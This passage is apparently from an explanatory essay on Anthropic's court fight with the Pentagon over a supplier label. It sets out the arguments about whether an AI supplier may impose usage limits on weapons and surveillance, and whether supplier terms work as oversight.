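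On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

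### May a supplier set limits?

The two courts disagreed about what the government may do to a company that insists on limits the Pentagon rejects. Neither held that suppliers are barred from proposing limits or that the Pentagon must accept them.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive. A supplier that reserves control over lawful uses also leaves commanders unsure what will work in a crisis, as Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception, which would be absurd during a missile salvo. However, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought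 any restriction on operations beyond its usage terms, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

One argument in Anthropic's favour is that a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails. An aircraft maker can publish a maximum load without taking control of military decisions. The Pentagon's own 2020 principles require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses", which is hard to reconcile with a contract for any lawful use unless officials define the uses. Limiting the contract to lawful uses would not have excluded autonomous weapons, because the directive permits them. The manufacturer's knowledge is a better argument for the limit on weapons, which Amodei based largely on reliability, than for the limit on surveillance, which was also a judgment about what the law ought to forbid.

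Michael's memorandum also warned that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, and Judge Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's pre-deployment tests would miss such biases. If those tests cannot find hidden biases in Claude, the Pentagon cannot rely on them to find such biases in Claude's replacement.

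A supplier's terms are a weak form of oversight. They bind the buyer only while it uses that product, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic's two limits did not stop the Pentagon from using Claude in Maven, where people still approved the targets. Anthropic could not see how the military used its model or block a prohibited use, so even an agreed limit would have depended on the Pentagon to follow it.
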